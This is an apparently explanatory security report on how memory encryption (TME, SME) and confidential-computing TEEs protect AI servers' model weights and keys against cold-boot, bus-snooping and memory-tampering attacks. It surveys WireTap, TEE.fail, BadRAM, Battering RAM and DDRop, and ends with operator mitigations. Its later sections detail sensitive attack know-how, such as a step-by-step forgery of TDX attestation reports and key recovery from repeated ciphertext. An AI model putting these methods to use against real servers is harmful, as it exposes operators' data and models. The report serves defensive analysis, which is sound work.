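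Yitbarek and colleagues proposed replacing the scrambler with a real cipher that generates its pattern from a secret key and the address. It would do this while the data is still on its way from DRAM, which would hide the decryption delay that TME and SME add to reads. However, the pattern for each address would stay the same until reboot, so the design would protect against an attacker who sees memory once but not one who watches the bus.

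### The same attacks with TME or SME active

With encryption on, the result depends on whether the attacker can still use the key under which the server wrote the data.

| Attack | State of the old key | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Move a module to another machine | In the original processor until it resets or loses power | Ciphertext |
| Force a reboot into another system | Replaced by a new key | Ciphertext or noise |
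| Steal the whole server while it is off | Gone | At most, decaying ciphertext |
| Steal the whole server while it is powered | Active in the processor | Ciphertext on the modules, but a running system that can decrypt it |

An attacker who cools a module and moves it to another machine preserves the ciphertext but not the key, which is in the original processor. AES-XTS works best when an attacker sees the ciphertext only once, and Intel gives a cold boot as its example of this. Encryption also makes decay more destructive, since one wrong bit turns a whole 16-byte block into noise on decryption. With 1% of bits wrong at random, even someone who had the key would lose about 72% of the blocks.

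An attacker can force the server to reboot into a small program that copies memory. The modules stay in place, so their contents have little time to decay, and the program need not overwrite much. Latzo, Hantke and colleagues (2025) found in *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware* that rebooting into a copying tool and running it changed only 1.6% of memory. They used a virtual machine with 2 GB of memory, so the test measured overwriting, not physical decay.

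An AI server would probably erase more because it uses error-correcting memory. Reading such memory before writing to it can cause errors, so the firmware normally fills all of it with a fixed pattern at boot. 3mdeb couldn't obtain usable results from a Supermicro board for this reason. An attacker can avoid the erasure by moving the modules to a machine that doesn't overwrite memory at boot.

Encryption protects the data even if the firmware doesn't erase it. After the reset, the processor has a new key, so a TME or TSME server decrypts the old contents to noise. Under SME, the attacker's system could read pages without setting the C-bit, but it would get the old ciphertext. 3mdeb used firmware with TME switched off for its DDR5 desktop tests. With TME on and a new key at each boot, the memory would have appeared fully decayed even if the cells had kept their data.

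This protection depends on the key changing at each reboot. If an Intel server's firmware supplies the ephemeral value and reuses it, a forced reboot could bring back the old key and make the old data readable. An operator should ask the server's manufacturer where the value comes from.

If a thief steals a server that is off, the processor has already lost the memory encryption key, and the DRAM contents usually fade within seconds or minutes anyway. On Intel, the secret fused into the chip remains, but it isn't enough to derive the old key. The thief's best target is the disks. Halderman and colleagues point out that a computer may automatically unlock its encrypted disk at startup, using a key held in a security chip. A thief can then switch it on, let it load the disk key into DRAM and perform a cold-boot attack. TME or SME would prevent the cold-boot attack, but the thief would still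 have a running server with its disk unlocked. To avoid this, the operator can have the server fetch its disk key over the data centre's network, from a service that a stolen machine can't reach.

If a thief steals a server and keeps it running, the processor keeps the key and decrypts memory for the software as usual. Removing the modules yields ciphertext, and restarting the server destroys the key, so the thief has to attack the live system through its software, a device or the memory bus. Encryption also lets the data centre respond to a break-in by cutting the power, which destroys the key immediately. Without encryption, a cooled module could stay readable for minutes after the power cut.

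### One stolen module out of 16

Suppose an unencrypted server has 1 TB of weights in DRAM, stored at 8 bits each and spread evenly over 16 modules. Each module holds a sixteenth of the model:

```
1 TB / 16 = 62.5 GB per module
```

If the memory controllers send consecutive 64-byte lines to the modules in turn, each module receives one line out of every 1,024 bytes. A thief with one module would have runs of 64 consecutive weights separated by gaps of 960. The operating system may also have scattered the weight file's 4 KB pages across memory, and the tables that record their order are spread over all the modules too. Real servers use more complicated layouts, which manufacturers usually don't publish.

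The thief couldn't run the model from these pieces, though comparing them with a public model might show whether one derives from the other. A thief who stole all 16 modules and kept them cold could recover the whole model.

Spreading data across modules protects small secrets less well. The key schedule for AES-256 takes up 240 bytes, or about four lines, and any one of those lines is enough to calculate the rest. In this layout, four of the 16 modules would each hold enough to recover the key, so a thief who took one at random would have about a one-in-four chance of recovering it. XTS disk encryption needs two such keys, so a single module might still not be enough to unlock the disk.

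With memory encryption on, the stolen module holds 62.5 GB of ciphertext. Taking the other 15 gives the thief more ciphertext but no key.

### Non-volatile memory, standby and unencrypted areas

Non-volatile modules keep their contents without power, so a thief doesn't need to cool them or hurry. If a server uses them as ordinary memory, TME can encrypt them with a key that changes at reboot, and a stolen module is then as unreadable as an encrypted DRAM module. If the server uses them for storage, its software has to be able to read the data after a restart.

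Intel offers two ways to do this. In the first, the processor derives the same TME key again after a power cycle. A module stolen on its own would still be unreadable elsewhere, because the key depends on a secret in the original processor. However, a thief who took the whole server could switch it on and have the processor decrypt the old contents. In the second, software supplies a key through TME-MK, and the protection depends on where the software keeps that key. If the key is on an unencrypted disk in the same server, a thief who takes the server gets the key along with the memory modules.

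AMD's SME key changes at every reset, so data encrypted with it on a non-volatile module becomes unreadable after a restart. An operator who wants to keep the data would have to leave those pages outside SME and encrypt them in software.

Standby creates a similar problem. The machine keeps refreshing its DRAM, and firmware can configure some Intel processors to save the TME key and restore it when the machine wakes. If a thief takes a sleeping server and keeps it powered, the server can therefore wake with its memory still readable to the running system. AI servers rarely need standby, so an operator should disable it and check that bit 3 of register 982H, which enables key saving, is 0.

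It's also worth protecting the firmware against unauthorised changes, because altered firmware might try to restore a saved key after an ordinary reboot.

A thief can read anything the server never encrypted, such as data in a TME exclusion range, ordinary memory under TME bypass, or SME pages without the C-bit set.

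## Judging protection against someone watching the memory bus

An attacker who records the memory bus for days sees a server write to the same addresses repeatedly. TME and SME encrypt this data deterministically, so the same value written to the same address produces the same ciphertext, and the attacker can tell when a value repeats. Researchers have used these repeats to recover cryptographic keys from recent Intel and AMD servers. Model weights are much harder to recover this way, because a 16-byte block of weights has far too many possible values to guess.

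### What a passive interposer records

A passive interposer copies the signals between a DIMM and its socket to a recorder. For each transfer, the attacker learns the ciphertext, the address and whether the processor was reading or writing. The address travels unencrypted because the memory module uses it to select cells. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019) showed that an attacker can break an enclave's confidentiality using these addresses alone, because they reveal in detail which data a program uses.

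On an AI server, addresses could reveal users' text. If a model keeps a table in host DRAM with one row for each token (a word or part of a word), the program reads a token's row whenever that token occurs. An attacker who worked out the table's layout could then turn the addresses back into text. Addresses reveal much less about the weights of a dense model, because the program reads every weight in the same order whatever the input.

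The attacker can see only some memory accesses. Lee and colleagues point out that a request reaches the bus only if the data isn't in the processor's last-level cache, so frequently used rows rarely show up. An interposer also covers only part of the memory. The equipment in *TEE.fail* monitored one memory channel, while Intel requires at least eight DDR5 DIMMs, or 16 channels, to activate SGX or TDX.

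If a server moves 400 GB/s spread evenly over 16 channels, each channel carries 25 GB/s, and recording everything on one channel would fill 1 TB in 40 seconds. The attacker therefore needs a way to know when to record.

### Zeros, ones and zeros again

In this example, a program writes three values in turn to the same 16-byte block. The ciphertexts are invented. The last column shows what a scheme with a counter that changes with each write, like the original SGX, might produce.

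| Write | Data | Ciphertext with AES-XTS | Ciphertext with a write counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All zeros | 5c 19 … | 5c 19 … |
| 2 | All ones | e2 7b … | 91 3e … |
| 3 | All zeros | 5c 19 … | 08 d4 … |

With AES-XTS, the attacker can tell that writes 1 and 3 contained the same data and write 2 contained different data, without knowing any of the values. That can be enough to reveal a secret. *CipherGuard* (2025) gives the example of a program that swaps two values if a secret bit is 1 and leaves them in place if it is 0. The ciphertext changes only when the program swaps them, so the attacker can infer the bit. Researchers call this a collision attack.

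In a dictionary attack, the attacker also works out what each ciphertext stands for. Operating systems usually fill a page with zeros before giving it to a program, so an attacker who recognises this step learns that "5c 19 …" means zeros in this block. When the same ciphertext appears in write 3, the attacker knows the program wrote zeros. Each further known value adds an entry to the dictionary.

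Each dictionary covers one 16-byte block at one address. A cache line needs four dictionaries, as Intel explains, and 1 GB of memory needs about 67 million. A reboot with a new key makes them all useless. The attacker never learns the AES key, so a value that isn't in the dictionary stays secret.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used this weakness against Intel's SGX in an attack called WireTap. Underhill reported in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (2 October 2025) that the researchers had extracted cryptographic keys from the memory traffic of DDR4 servers. Later that month, the researchers published TEE.fail, which extended the attack to DDR5.

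| | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Processors | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD EPYC with Zen 5 cores |
| TEEs attacked | SGX | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |
| Equipment cost | About $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Software access | Control of the host's operating system | A modified operating system kernel |
| Keys recovered | An SGX attestation key | Intel's provisioning key for one machine, signing keys in an AMD confidential VM, and a blockchain node's private key |

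Intel's announcement about *TEE.fail* adds fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 to the affected processors. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, puts the cost of the interposers used in WireTap and Battering RAM, a separate attack that tampers with memory addresses, at $50 to $1,000.

Before these attacks, the usual estimate for such a setup was about $170,000, which *TEE.fail* traces to the work of Lee and colleagues. The TEE.fail team cut the cost by a factor of at least 170 by using second-hand parts and outdated logic analysers, instruments that record digital signals. An operator therefore can't assume that only a government or a large company could afford to watch the bus.

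The TEE.fail attacker needs much more than the interposer. The team worked out which addresses map to which DIMM, then changed the kernel so that it placed the data they wanted on the channel they were watching. They flushed the caches to force that data onto the bus. They also controlled the protected program's execution closely enough to match each step to the recorded bus traffic.

The key leaked through the way signing software does its arithmetic. To sign a message, the software multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a secret number, k. It saves time by calculating a table of multiples in advance and then processing k a few bits at a time. If it takes 4 bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k needs 64 lookups:

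```
256 bits / 4 bits per lookup = 64 lookups
2^4 = 16 possible entries for each lookup
```

The attacker builds a dictionary for the table and matches the result of each lookup to an entry, which reveals 4 bits of k. In the signature scheme ECDSA, anyone who knows k and the finished signature can calculate the private key. The TEE.fail team needed to watch only one signing operation. The common defense of writing "constant-time" code doesn't help here. Neither the speed of such code nor the addresses it uses depend on the secret, but the values it writes still do.

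On Intel, the team recovered the Provisioning Certification Key from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date. Attestation for both SGX and TDX depends on this key, so the team could use it to sign false reports that TDX or SGX was protecting an unprotected program.

On an AMD processor, researchers extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL cryptography library running in a confidential VM. The processor supported ciphertext hiding, a newer AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory but doesn't stop someone from reading it on the memory bus.

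The forged reports also undermined attestation for NVIDIA GPUs. The team could present another computer's GPU attestation as their own. They then ran a language-model front end and a programming notebook service without any TEE protection, and both passed NVIDIA's confidential computing checks. They didn't have to break the GPU's own protection.

An attacker who can forge an attestation report has a much easier way to steal a model than reading its weights from the bus. If the model's owner releases the decryption key to any machine with a valid attestation, the attacker can use the forged report to request the key and decrypt the whole model.

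Better protection for the attestation key wouldn't solve the problem, because the same method works on other secrets. TEE.fail also describes taking a private key directly from an enclave on a node of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data confidential, and using it to get the master key for the entire network.

### What the vendors claim

Intel published the first version of its paper on memory protections in November 2025, a month after the TEE.fail disclosure. The April 2026 revision rates SGX and TDX against physical attacks as follows:

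| Physical attack | Logical integrity mode | Cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | Partial protection | Partial protection |
| Loss of integrity | No protection | Partial protection |
| Replay of old data | No protection | No protection |

For confidentiality, "partial" means protection only from an attacker who sees the ciphertext once. The optional integrity mode doesn't improve this, because it uses the same encryption. The table covers only SGX and TDX, but Intel applies the same limit to TME and TME-MK in its discussion of dictionary attacks.

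Kaplan claimed in 2016 that SME and SEV defend against probing of the DRAM interface. This is still reasonable if the attacker records each ciphertext once, because the probe picks up only encrypted data, but it doesn't hold if the attacker leaves the probe in place.

Neither company can easily fix this on processors already in use. According to *TEE.fail*, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic. Some confidential-computing customers now check that a server is in a trusted data centre, or accept only specific processors they know to be in one. An operator who relies on plain TME or SME also needs physical security against interposers.

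### What carries over to plain TME and SME

TEE.fail didn't test SME or TME on its own, but the encryption weakness applies to both because they use the same deterministic encryption as the TEEs.

TEE.fail assumes an attacker who controls the software, but that assumption applies less readily to TME and SME. Anyone who controls the kernel can already read memory directly, so watching the bus mainly helps an outsider who has installed a device but can't log in. Without control of the software, that person can't carry out most of the steps in TEE.fail.

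| What TEE.fail relied on | What an outsider has on plain TME or SME |
|---|---|
| Repeated data gives repeated ciphertext | The same |
| Secrets placed on the watched channel | Whatever happens to be stored there |
| Caches flushed on demand | Only the data that the caches write out or fetch by themselves |
| The program controlled step by step | A continuous recording in which the attacker has to find the right moment |
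| Ciphertexts matched to known values | Common values such as zeros, and perhaps data sent over the network |

An outsider may still be able to influence what the server writes to DRAM. Someone who sends prompts to an inference service knows their text, and the server will probably store some of it there. But the outsider can't choose the address, and a short prompt may never leave the cache. If the server uses a key thousands of times a day, an attacker with months of recordings might eventually succeed by chance. Such an attack can't be ruled out, but *TEE.fail* doesn't show that it works.

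A shared server creates an intermediate case. Suppose an attacker rents a virtual machine on a host with plain TME, and an accomplice installs an interposer and records the ciphertexts of another customer's page. If the hypervisor later gives that physical page to the attacker's virtual machine, the attacker can write guesses to it and see whether any of them produces a recorded ciphertext. This works only because both virtual machines use the same key, so giving each its own TME-MK key would prevent it. An operator who rents out virtual machines therefore has a reason to use per-VM keys even if customers trust the hypervisor.

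### Why weights are harder to recover than keys

A dictionary attack works best when a block can have only a few possible values. In the signing example, the attacker had to distinguish 16 table entries, but a block of weights has far more possible values.

Consider weights in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Eight of them fill one 16-byte block. Each has a sign bit, 7 bits for the fraction, and 8 bits for the exponent, which gives the weight's rough size. The sign and fraction are close to random. The exponent is more predictable because most weights in a layer are of similar size. If the weights follow a bell curve, the exponent contains only about 2.5 bits of information:

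```
one weight    = 1 + 7 + 2.5 = about 10.5 bits
eight weights = 8 × 10.5    = about 84 bits
```

If neighbouring weights are independent, as this estimate assumes, an attacker would have around 2^84 (about 2 × 10^25) plausible values to try for each block. At a billion guesses per second, that would take roughly 600 million years for each block, and a terabyte of weights has 62.5 billion blocks. Smaller formats don't make guessing easier, because more weights fit in each block. A block holds 32 weights at 4 bits each, and even if each carried only 3 bits of information, the total would be 96 bits.

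Repeated ciphertext doesn't help the attacker much either. An inference server writes the weights to DRAM when it loads them and then only reads them, so the attacker sees the same ciphertext each time a block is read. During training the weights change, but a block rarely returns to the same eight values.

The estimate fails if the attacker already knows roughly what the weights are. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a public model so lightly that each weight is unchanged or has moved one step up or down. A block of eight weights then has only 3^8, or 6,561, possible values. An attacker who could write guesses to the same address under the same key, such as the customer who receives a recycled page, could test them all in a moment. Such an attacker could also confirm that a server is running a particular public model.

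Blocks of zeros are another exception. If half of a model's weights are zero and scattered at random, about one block in 256 contains only zeros, and an attacker may be able to recognise these blocks. This would reveal a little about the model's structure but none of the other weights.

### Weights that leak through intermediate results

*HyperTheft* appears to contradict this estimate. In it, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used repeated ciphertext to produce working substitutes for neural networks running in a TEE. They observed the intermediate results that the network calculates from the weights and the input, rather than the stored weights, which the program had loaded before the attack began.

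Intermediate results repeat more often than weights. Most are floating-point numbers that almost never match exactly, but some steps in a network turn many different inputs into the same output. ReLU, a common function, replaces every negative number with zero, for example. Yuan and colleagues recorded a 1 whenever two consecutive writes to an address gave the same ciphertext and a 0 otherwise. They ignored the majority of addresses, which never showed a repeat.

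The researchers then trained a "hyper-network", a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. They trained it on recordings of their own models, which handled the same type of input as the victim model but performed different tasks. Given a recording of the victim, the hyper-network generated weights for a new model intended to perform the victim's task.

The substitutes for two-class models reached 77% to 97% accuracy from a single recording, compared with 90% to 98% for the originals. On a ten-class image task, a simple substitute reached 68% to 73%, and a vote among 21 variants raised this to between 91% and 94%. Starting with a substitute also reduced the number of queries an attacker needed to match the victim model, from at least 80% of the size of the victim's training data to about 15%.

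These results provide little evidence about whether an attacker could steal a large language model's weights. The hyper-network compresses each recording into 64 numbers before it generates anything. At 32 bits each, that is 256 bytes, far too little to describe even a small model's weights. The hyper-network uses the recording mostly to identify which task to imitate and fills in the rest from its training, so a substitute can be useful without being a copy of the original.

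The method would also be hard to scale up. Yuan and colleagues treat a choice between ten classes as ten yes-or-no questions, each with its own substitute model and at least one recording. A language model may choose each token from 100,000 possibilities. They also recovered only some of the layers of the largest networks they tested, which were image models called vision transformers.

The recordings were cleaner than an interposer would capture. For most of the models, Yuan and colleagues simulated the attack with a tool that logs a program's memory writes directly. The method still worked when they removed 63 of every 64 writes, but a real cache doesn't drop writes at regular intervals. A memory bus also carries traffic from every program on the server. *Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier attacks of this kind lacked a complete implementation and assumed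 that the attacker could separate the victim's writes from other traffic.

Yan and colleagues built a complete attack that recovers information about prompts rather than weights. A malicious hypervisor moves different pages of an AMD confidential VM to the same physical address, where equal data gives equal ciphertext. The most common ciphertext there usually encrypts zeros, so the attacker can find the zeros in other pages. In a language model that uses ReLU, the pattern of zeros reveals information about the tokens in the prompt.

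Someone with only an interposer can't move pages around like this. However, the server reuses memory for different data, so the attacker may learn the ciphertext for zeros at each address over time. This is mainly a risk when a server runs the model on its CPU, because on a GPU server most intermediate results stay in GPU memory and never cross the host's memory bus.

### Adding randomness in software

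Programs can reduce the leak by never writing sensitive data to memory in the same form twice. Intel suggests either putting random bytes in the unused part of a 16-byte block or XORing the data with a random value before writing it. AES mixes the whole block, so changing any byte gives a completely different ciphertext.

Suppose a program stores 8 bytes of a key in each block and fills the other 8 with new random bytes at every write. Each piece of the key then has 2^64 possible ciphertexts, and a repeat becomes likely only after several billion writes. With 4 random bytes instead of 8, a repeat becomes likely after fewer than 100,000 writes.

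The random bytes have to change at every write. Intel warns that adding them once only makes the dictionary larger, because the block still repeats whenever the program writes the same data. The random bytes also take up memory, doubling the space the key needs in the 8-byte example. XOR needs extra memory too, because the program has to store each random value to recover the data.

It's also easy to miss a copy of the secret, because a signing program writes parts of it to temporary variables and the compiler may save others to memory when the processor runs out of registers. *CipherGuard* addresses this by having the compiler add the protection automatically. *Zebrafix* (2025) interleaves a program's data with other values so that every write changes the block. Both require new versions of the software, so the operator loses the main convenience of TME and SME. Neither hides which addresses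 a program uses.

Yuan and colleagues propose that neural network programs add a little random noise to intermediate results before writing them to memory. Networks tolerate small errors, so the effect on accuracy could be negligible, but the researchers didn't test this. The stored weights don't need this treatment, and padding a terabyte of them would require another terabyte of DRAM.

On an AI server, the best candidates for added randomness are the keys that sign messages, open network connections or decrypt the stored weights. They are small, programs use them repeatedly, and a thief who recovers one may be able to download the model. An operator who can't modify the software that handles these keys can move the signing and decryption to a hardware security module, so that long-lived keys never enter the server's DRAM.

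## Judging protection against someone altering memory traffic

An attacker who can change traffic on the memory bus can make a processor work with old data, even though every line in DRAM is still encrypted. TME and SME can't detect this, because neither stores anything that would show whether a line is current. Between December 2024 and September 2026, researchers demonstrated three attacks of this kind on confidential VMs and enclaves, using hardware that cost between $10 and $159. An attacker gains much less on a server that uses only TME or SME, unless they can also run a program or virtual machine on it.

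### How an old value comes back

Suppose a program keeps a flag at address A that is 1 if a user may open a model file and 0 if they may not. An administrator withdraws the permission, but the attacker blocks the write that would set the flag to 0. The ciphertexts in this example are invented.

| Step | Data the processor writes | Ciphertext it sends | Ciphertext in DRAM afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
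| 1 | 1 (access allowed) | 3f a8 … | 3f a8 … |
| 2 | 0 (access withdrawn) | c0 5d … | 3f a8 …, because the write never arrives |

The next time the program fetches the flag from DRAM, the memory controller decrypts 3f a8 … with the same key and tweak that produced it and gets 1, so the user still has access. Error correction doesn't catch this either. A line's error-correction code is sent with the line, so a blocked write leaves the old data in place with its matching old code.

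The attacker could also let the second write through and put 3f a8 … back later. Ciphertext that has been altered or copied to another address decrypts to noise, so the useful attacks put old ciphertext back at the address where the processor first wrote it.

Software can do this through an alias, a second address that leads to the same DRAM cells. Call the alias G, and let C be the ciphertext that the processor stored using address A. If software reads G, the controller decrypts C with the tweak for G and returns noise, N. But writing that noise back through G, under the same key, reverses the calculation:

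```
read through G:    N = D_G(C)
write through G:   E_G(N) = C
```

The attacker can therefore save an encrypted line and restore it later without knowing the key or the data. TEEs try to prevent this with access checks. Wilke, who helped develop the first of the three attacks, explains in a dissertation that SGX and TDX stop other software from reading or writing protected ciphertext, while SEV-SNP stops only writing. These checks depend on the address, so an alias can bypass them.

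### Three attacks in under two years

| | BadRAM | Battering RAM | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public | December 2024 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
| Method | A false module size creates aliases | An interposer switches aliases on after boot | An interposer drops writes |
| Memory | DDR4 and DDR5 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Hardware cost | About $10 | Under $50 | $159 in parts |
| Physical access | Once, to the module; sometimes none | Once, to install the interposer | Once, to install the interposer |
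| Control of the host's software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TEEs affected | SEV-SNP; the original SGX in part | Server SGX and SEV-SNP | TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP |

**BadRAM** exploits the SPD (serial presence detect) chip on each memory module, from which the processor reads the module's size and speed at startup. If the chip on a 32 GB module reports 64 GB, the processor uses one more address bit than the module has. The module ignores that bit, so every cell has two addresses, called aliases, 32 GB apart. *Rogue Memory*, the paper on the attack, reports tools that find the aliases in minutes.

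SEV-SNP keeps a table in DRAM that records which guest owns each page. AMD left this table unencrypted, so the researchers could edit it through an alias, then run code in a protected VM and decrypt its memory. They could also fake attestation by copying the fingerprint of a legitimate VM and substituting it for that of a VM with a backdoor, as Kowatek's *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* describes.

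BadRAM doesn't always need physical access. Some manufacturers leave the SPD chip unlocked, sometimes so that software can control the lights on gaming modules. An administrator can then rewrite the chip from the operating system.

AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists third- and fourth-generation EPYC processors as affected and rates the problem medium severity, 5.3 out of 10. That score counts a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' report that they decrypted a VM's memory. AMD released firmware that checks for memory aliases at boot. Intel already had such a check for TDX and server SGX, and the researchers couldn't exploit either.

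Battering RAM defeats the boot-time check by becoming active only after the check finishes. According to The Hacker News (2025), the interposer is transparent while the server starts, and the attacker then flips a switch that redirects protected addresses to memory they control. TechRadar describes the device as a set of analog switches that reroute or ground address lines, so that two addresses lead to the same memory cells. KU Leuven, where part of the team works, says the researchers extracted sensitive information from protected servers.

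Server SGX is especially exposed because all enclaves share one key. If an attacker puts a victim's old ciphertext back at an address that now belongs to the attacker's own enclave, the processor will decrypt it for them.

DDRop extended active attacks to current servers. DDR5's redesigned command format makes Battering RAM's address switching impractical, so De Meulemeester and colleagues built an interposer that makes the module reject a write as faulty and blocks the module's error report to the processor. The old ciphertext stays in place, and the processor continues running.

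The board runs at the memory's normal speed, whereas the passive interposer in TEE.fail required a slower bus, which an alert operator might have noticed. The $159 price is per board when building ten, and excludes labour and research. De Meulemeester and colleagues have released the board designs and firmware, so a later attacker wouldn't have to repeat most of the research.

### Forging an attestation report on TDX

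Each TDX virtual machine has page tables that determine which physical memory it can reach. The TDX module manages them and encrypts them with the VM's own key, so that a malicious hypervisor can't change them. In DDRop, the attacker starts a VM that contains a backdoor and makes it pass as a trusted one:

1. The hypervisor, which the attacker controls, gives the TDX module a page to use as a new page table for the attacker's VM. The page still contains ciphertext that the attacker prepared.
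2. The TDX module fills the page with empty entries, but the interposer drops those writes.
3. The processor decrypts the old ciphertext into page-table entries of the attacker's choice. The VM can now reach any physical address.
4. The VM opens its own control structure, where the TDX module recorded the VM's launch measurement, and replaces that measurement with the one for a trusted workload.
5. The VM requests an attestation report, and the TDX module produces a valid report with the false measurement.

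Step 3 works only if the old ciphertext matches the VM's key and the page's address, so the attacker's VM must have written it there earlier. De Meulemeester and colleagues say this step succeeds every time. The signature on the report is genuine, so a model owner who checks it has no reason to withhold the key that decrypts the weights.

The attacker can also attack another customer's VM directly. Under TDX's default mode, logical integrity, the attacker's VM can write to the victim's control structure. The victim has a different key, so the attacker's data decrypts to noise. One bit of that noise is the debug-mode flag, which has a 50% chance of being set. After five attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 97%. Once the flag is set, the hypervisor can use Intel's debugging interface to copy the victim's memory in plain text. Afterwards it restores the original ciphertext,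 and the victim's attestation looks normal.

Intel's optional cryptographic integrity mode stops only the second attack:

| What the attacker does | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses old data written under the attacker's own key | Accepted | Accepted |
| Overwrites another VM's memory under the wrong key | Accepted, and decrypts to noise | Detected |
| Forges the launch measurement of their own VM | Works | Works |
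| Switches a victim's VM to debug mode | Works | Blocked |

Data written under the wrong key fails the mode's integrity check, but an attacker can pass the check by restoring an old memory line along with its old authentication code. To forge an attestation report, the attacker needs only old data from their own VM.

*New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the researchers' claim that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, rather than only read data from it. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can interfere with protected VMs on AMD, but they describe forged attestation only for TDX.

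### What the attacker gains on a plain TME or SME host

All three projects attacked TEEs, so we can only infer their consequences for plain TME and SME. Neither has an attestation report to forge, and an attacker who already controls the host's software gains nothing from an interposer.

An outsider who has installed a device but can't run software on the server could mostly just do damage. Dropping writes at random would probably crash the machine within seconds. If a training server keeps its optimizer state in host DRAM, a more careful attacker might drop only some of the writes to that state. The affected values would stay a step behind, and the run would continue with slightly wrong numbers. But the attacker would have to pick out the optimizer state from encrypted traffic, and would still have no copy of the model.

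The more serious case is an attacker who has both an interposer and an ordinary account or rented virtual machine. Before an operating system gives a used page to a new program, it normally fills the page with zeros. If the interposer dropped those writes, the previous program's data would still be in DRAM. One key covers all ordinary memory, so the controller would decrypt the old data correctly for the new program. If the attacker's program received a page that had held cached model weights, it could read them in plain text.

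An interposer on one of 16 modules could drop only about a sixteenth of these writes, so over time the attacker could collect at most about a sixteenth of the weights, roughly what a thief could get from one unencrypted module.

The same gap could also give the attacker control of the host. The attacker's program could fill its memory with false page-table entries and release it. If the kernel then reused one of those pages for a page table and the interposer dropped the kernel's writes, the false entries would take effect. On TDX the attacker needs data encrypted with the right VM's key, but a plain host encrypts all ordinary data with the same key.

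Both scenarios are much harder than DDRop's demonstrations. Without control of the hypervisor, the attacker can't choose which page the system reuses or know exactly when it clears that page. The zeros may also stay in the processor's cache, in which case the new program reads them from there rather than from DRAM. Dropping another program's write could also crash the server.

On Intel, giving each virtual machine its own TME-MK key would block most of these attacks. Data left behind by one customer would decrypt to noise for the next, and so would false page-table entries when the hypervisor read them with its own key. Per-VM keys don't separate programs within the same virtual machine or stop an attacker from replaying old data encrypted under the same key. SME and TSME have only one key, so an operator who wants separate keys on AMD has to use SEV.

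### Whether these attacks are in scope

Intel and AMD both exclude interposer attacks from their TEEs' promised protections. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) states that Battering RAM is outside SEV-SNP's published threat model and that AMD plans no mitigation. According to Intel's announcement about *TEE.fail*, its out-of-scope statement also covers Battering RAM. In a statement on WireTap that Underhill quotes, Intel says AES-XTS provides "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities".

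De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed DDRop to Intel and AMD before publishing it. Both companies already consider it out of scope, so operators shouldn't count on a firmware update to prevent it.

AMD does sometimes release fixes for physical attacks. It issued firmware for BadRAM, which an attacker can also carry out in software on some modules. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* covers another attack that needs physical access. AMD considers that attack outside the threat model but released mitigations in December 2025 as an extra layer of defense. Firmware could address both problems, but it can't add freshness to an encryption engine that has nowhere to store the necessary counters.

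The researchers object that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose staff have access to the machines. Schneier makes the same argument about TEE.fail, saying that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access. The vendors can reply that their technical documents state the limits, and that they gave up freshness so that TEEs could cover a whole server's memory.

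Which side has the better argument depends on who owns the server. A company that runs its models on its own machines can follow the vendors' advice and protect the racks, but a customer who rents a confidential VM has to rely on the cloud provider to do that, and the cloud provider is the party the customer doesn't want to trust. For that customer, "protected from the cloud provider" overstates what TDX or SEV-SNP offers today.

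### What an operator can do

No measure that an operator can add to an existing server fully covers all three attacks:

| Measure | BadRAM | Battering RAM | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded racks and tamper seals | Helps, unless software can rewrite the SPD chip | Helps | Helps |
| Looking for added boards | Finds nothing | Can find the interposer | Can find the interposer |
| Comparing reported memory size with the labels | Can reveal it | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
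| Alias check at boot | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Encryption with freshness | Prevents old data from returning | Prevents it | Prevents it |

Locks, cameras and a rule that nobody opens a server alone make DDRop harder to install. But an attacker can install it in minutes, and may be a technician who is allowed to open the rack. A locked rack also doesn't stop someone from planting a device during delivery or a government from compelling access.

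Installing an interposer requires removing a memory module, which normally means switching the server off. An operator can therefore treat every unexplained shutdown as possible tampering, and keep weights and credentials off the machine until someone has looked inside. This precaution would miss an insider who waits to install the interposer during scheduled maintenance.

Tamper-evidence measures, such as numbered seals and a switch that records when the case opens, can show that someone has been inside the server. Because legitimate repairs also break seals and open the case, these measures are useful only if staff check them against the repair records. A seal applied on arrival can't reveal a device that came with the server.

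**Inspection at receipt and after repair.** When a server arrives, staff can photograph its memory sockets and record the modules' serial numbers, then check both against the server after every repair. An interposer sits between the module and its socket, so a careful inspector should be able to see it. A modified module with the interposer's circuit built in would be much harder to spot.

BadRAM adds no extra board, but it changes the reported memory capacity. A server with sixteen 32 GB modules should report 512 GB, but would report 544 GB if one module reported 64 GB. An attacker who controls the firmware might hide the difference, so it's better to read each module's reported capacity in a separate, trusted machine.

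AMD recommends modules that lock the SPD chip. On a Linux desktop or laptop with DDR4, *Rogue Memory* suggests using `i2cdetect` to scan the bus that connects to these chips. If devices are visible at addresses 0x31 and 0x34, the modules aren't locked. A lock stops software from making changes, but someone holding the module can still replace the chip.

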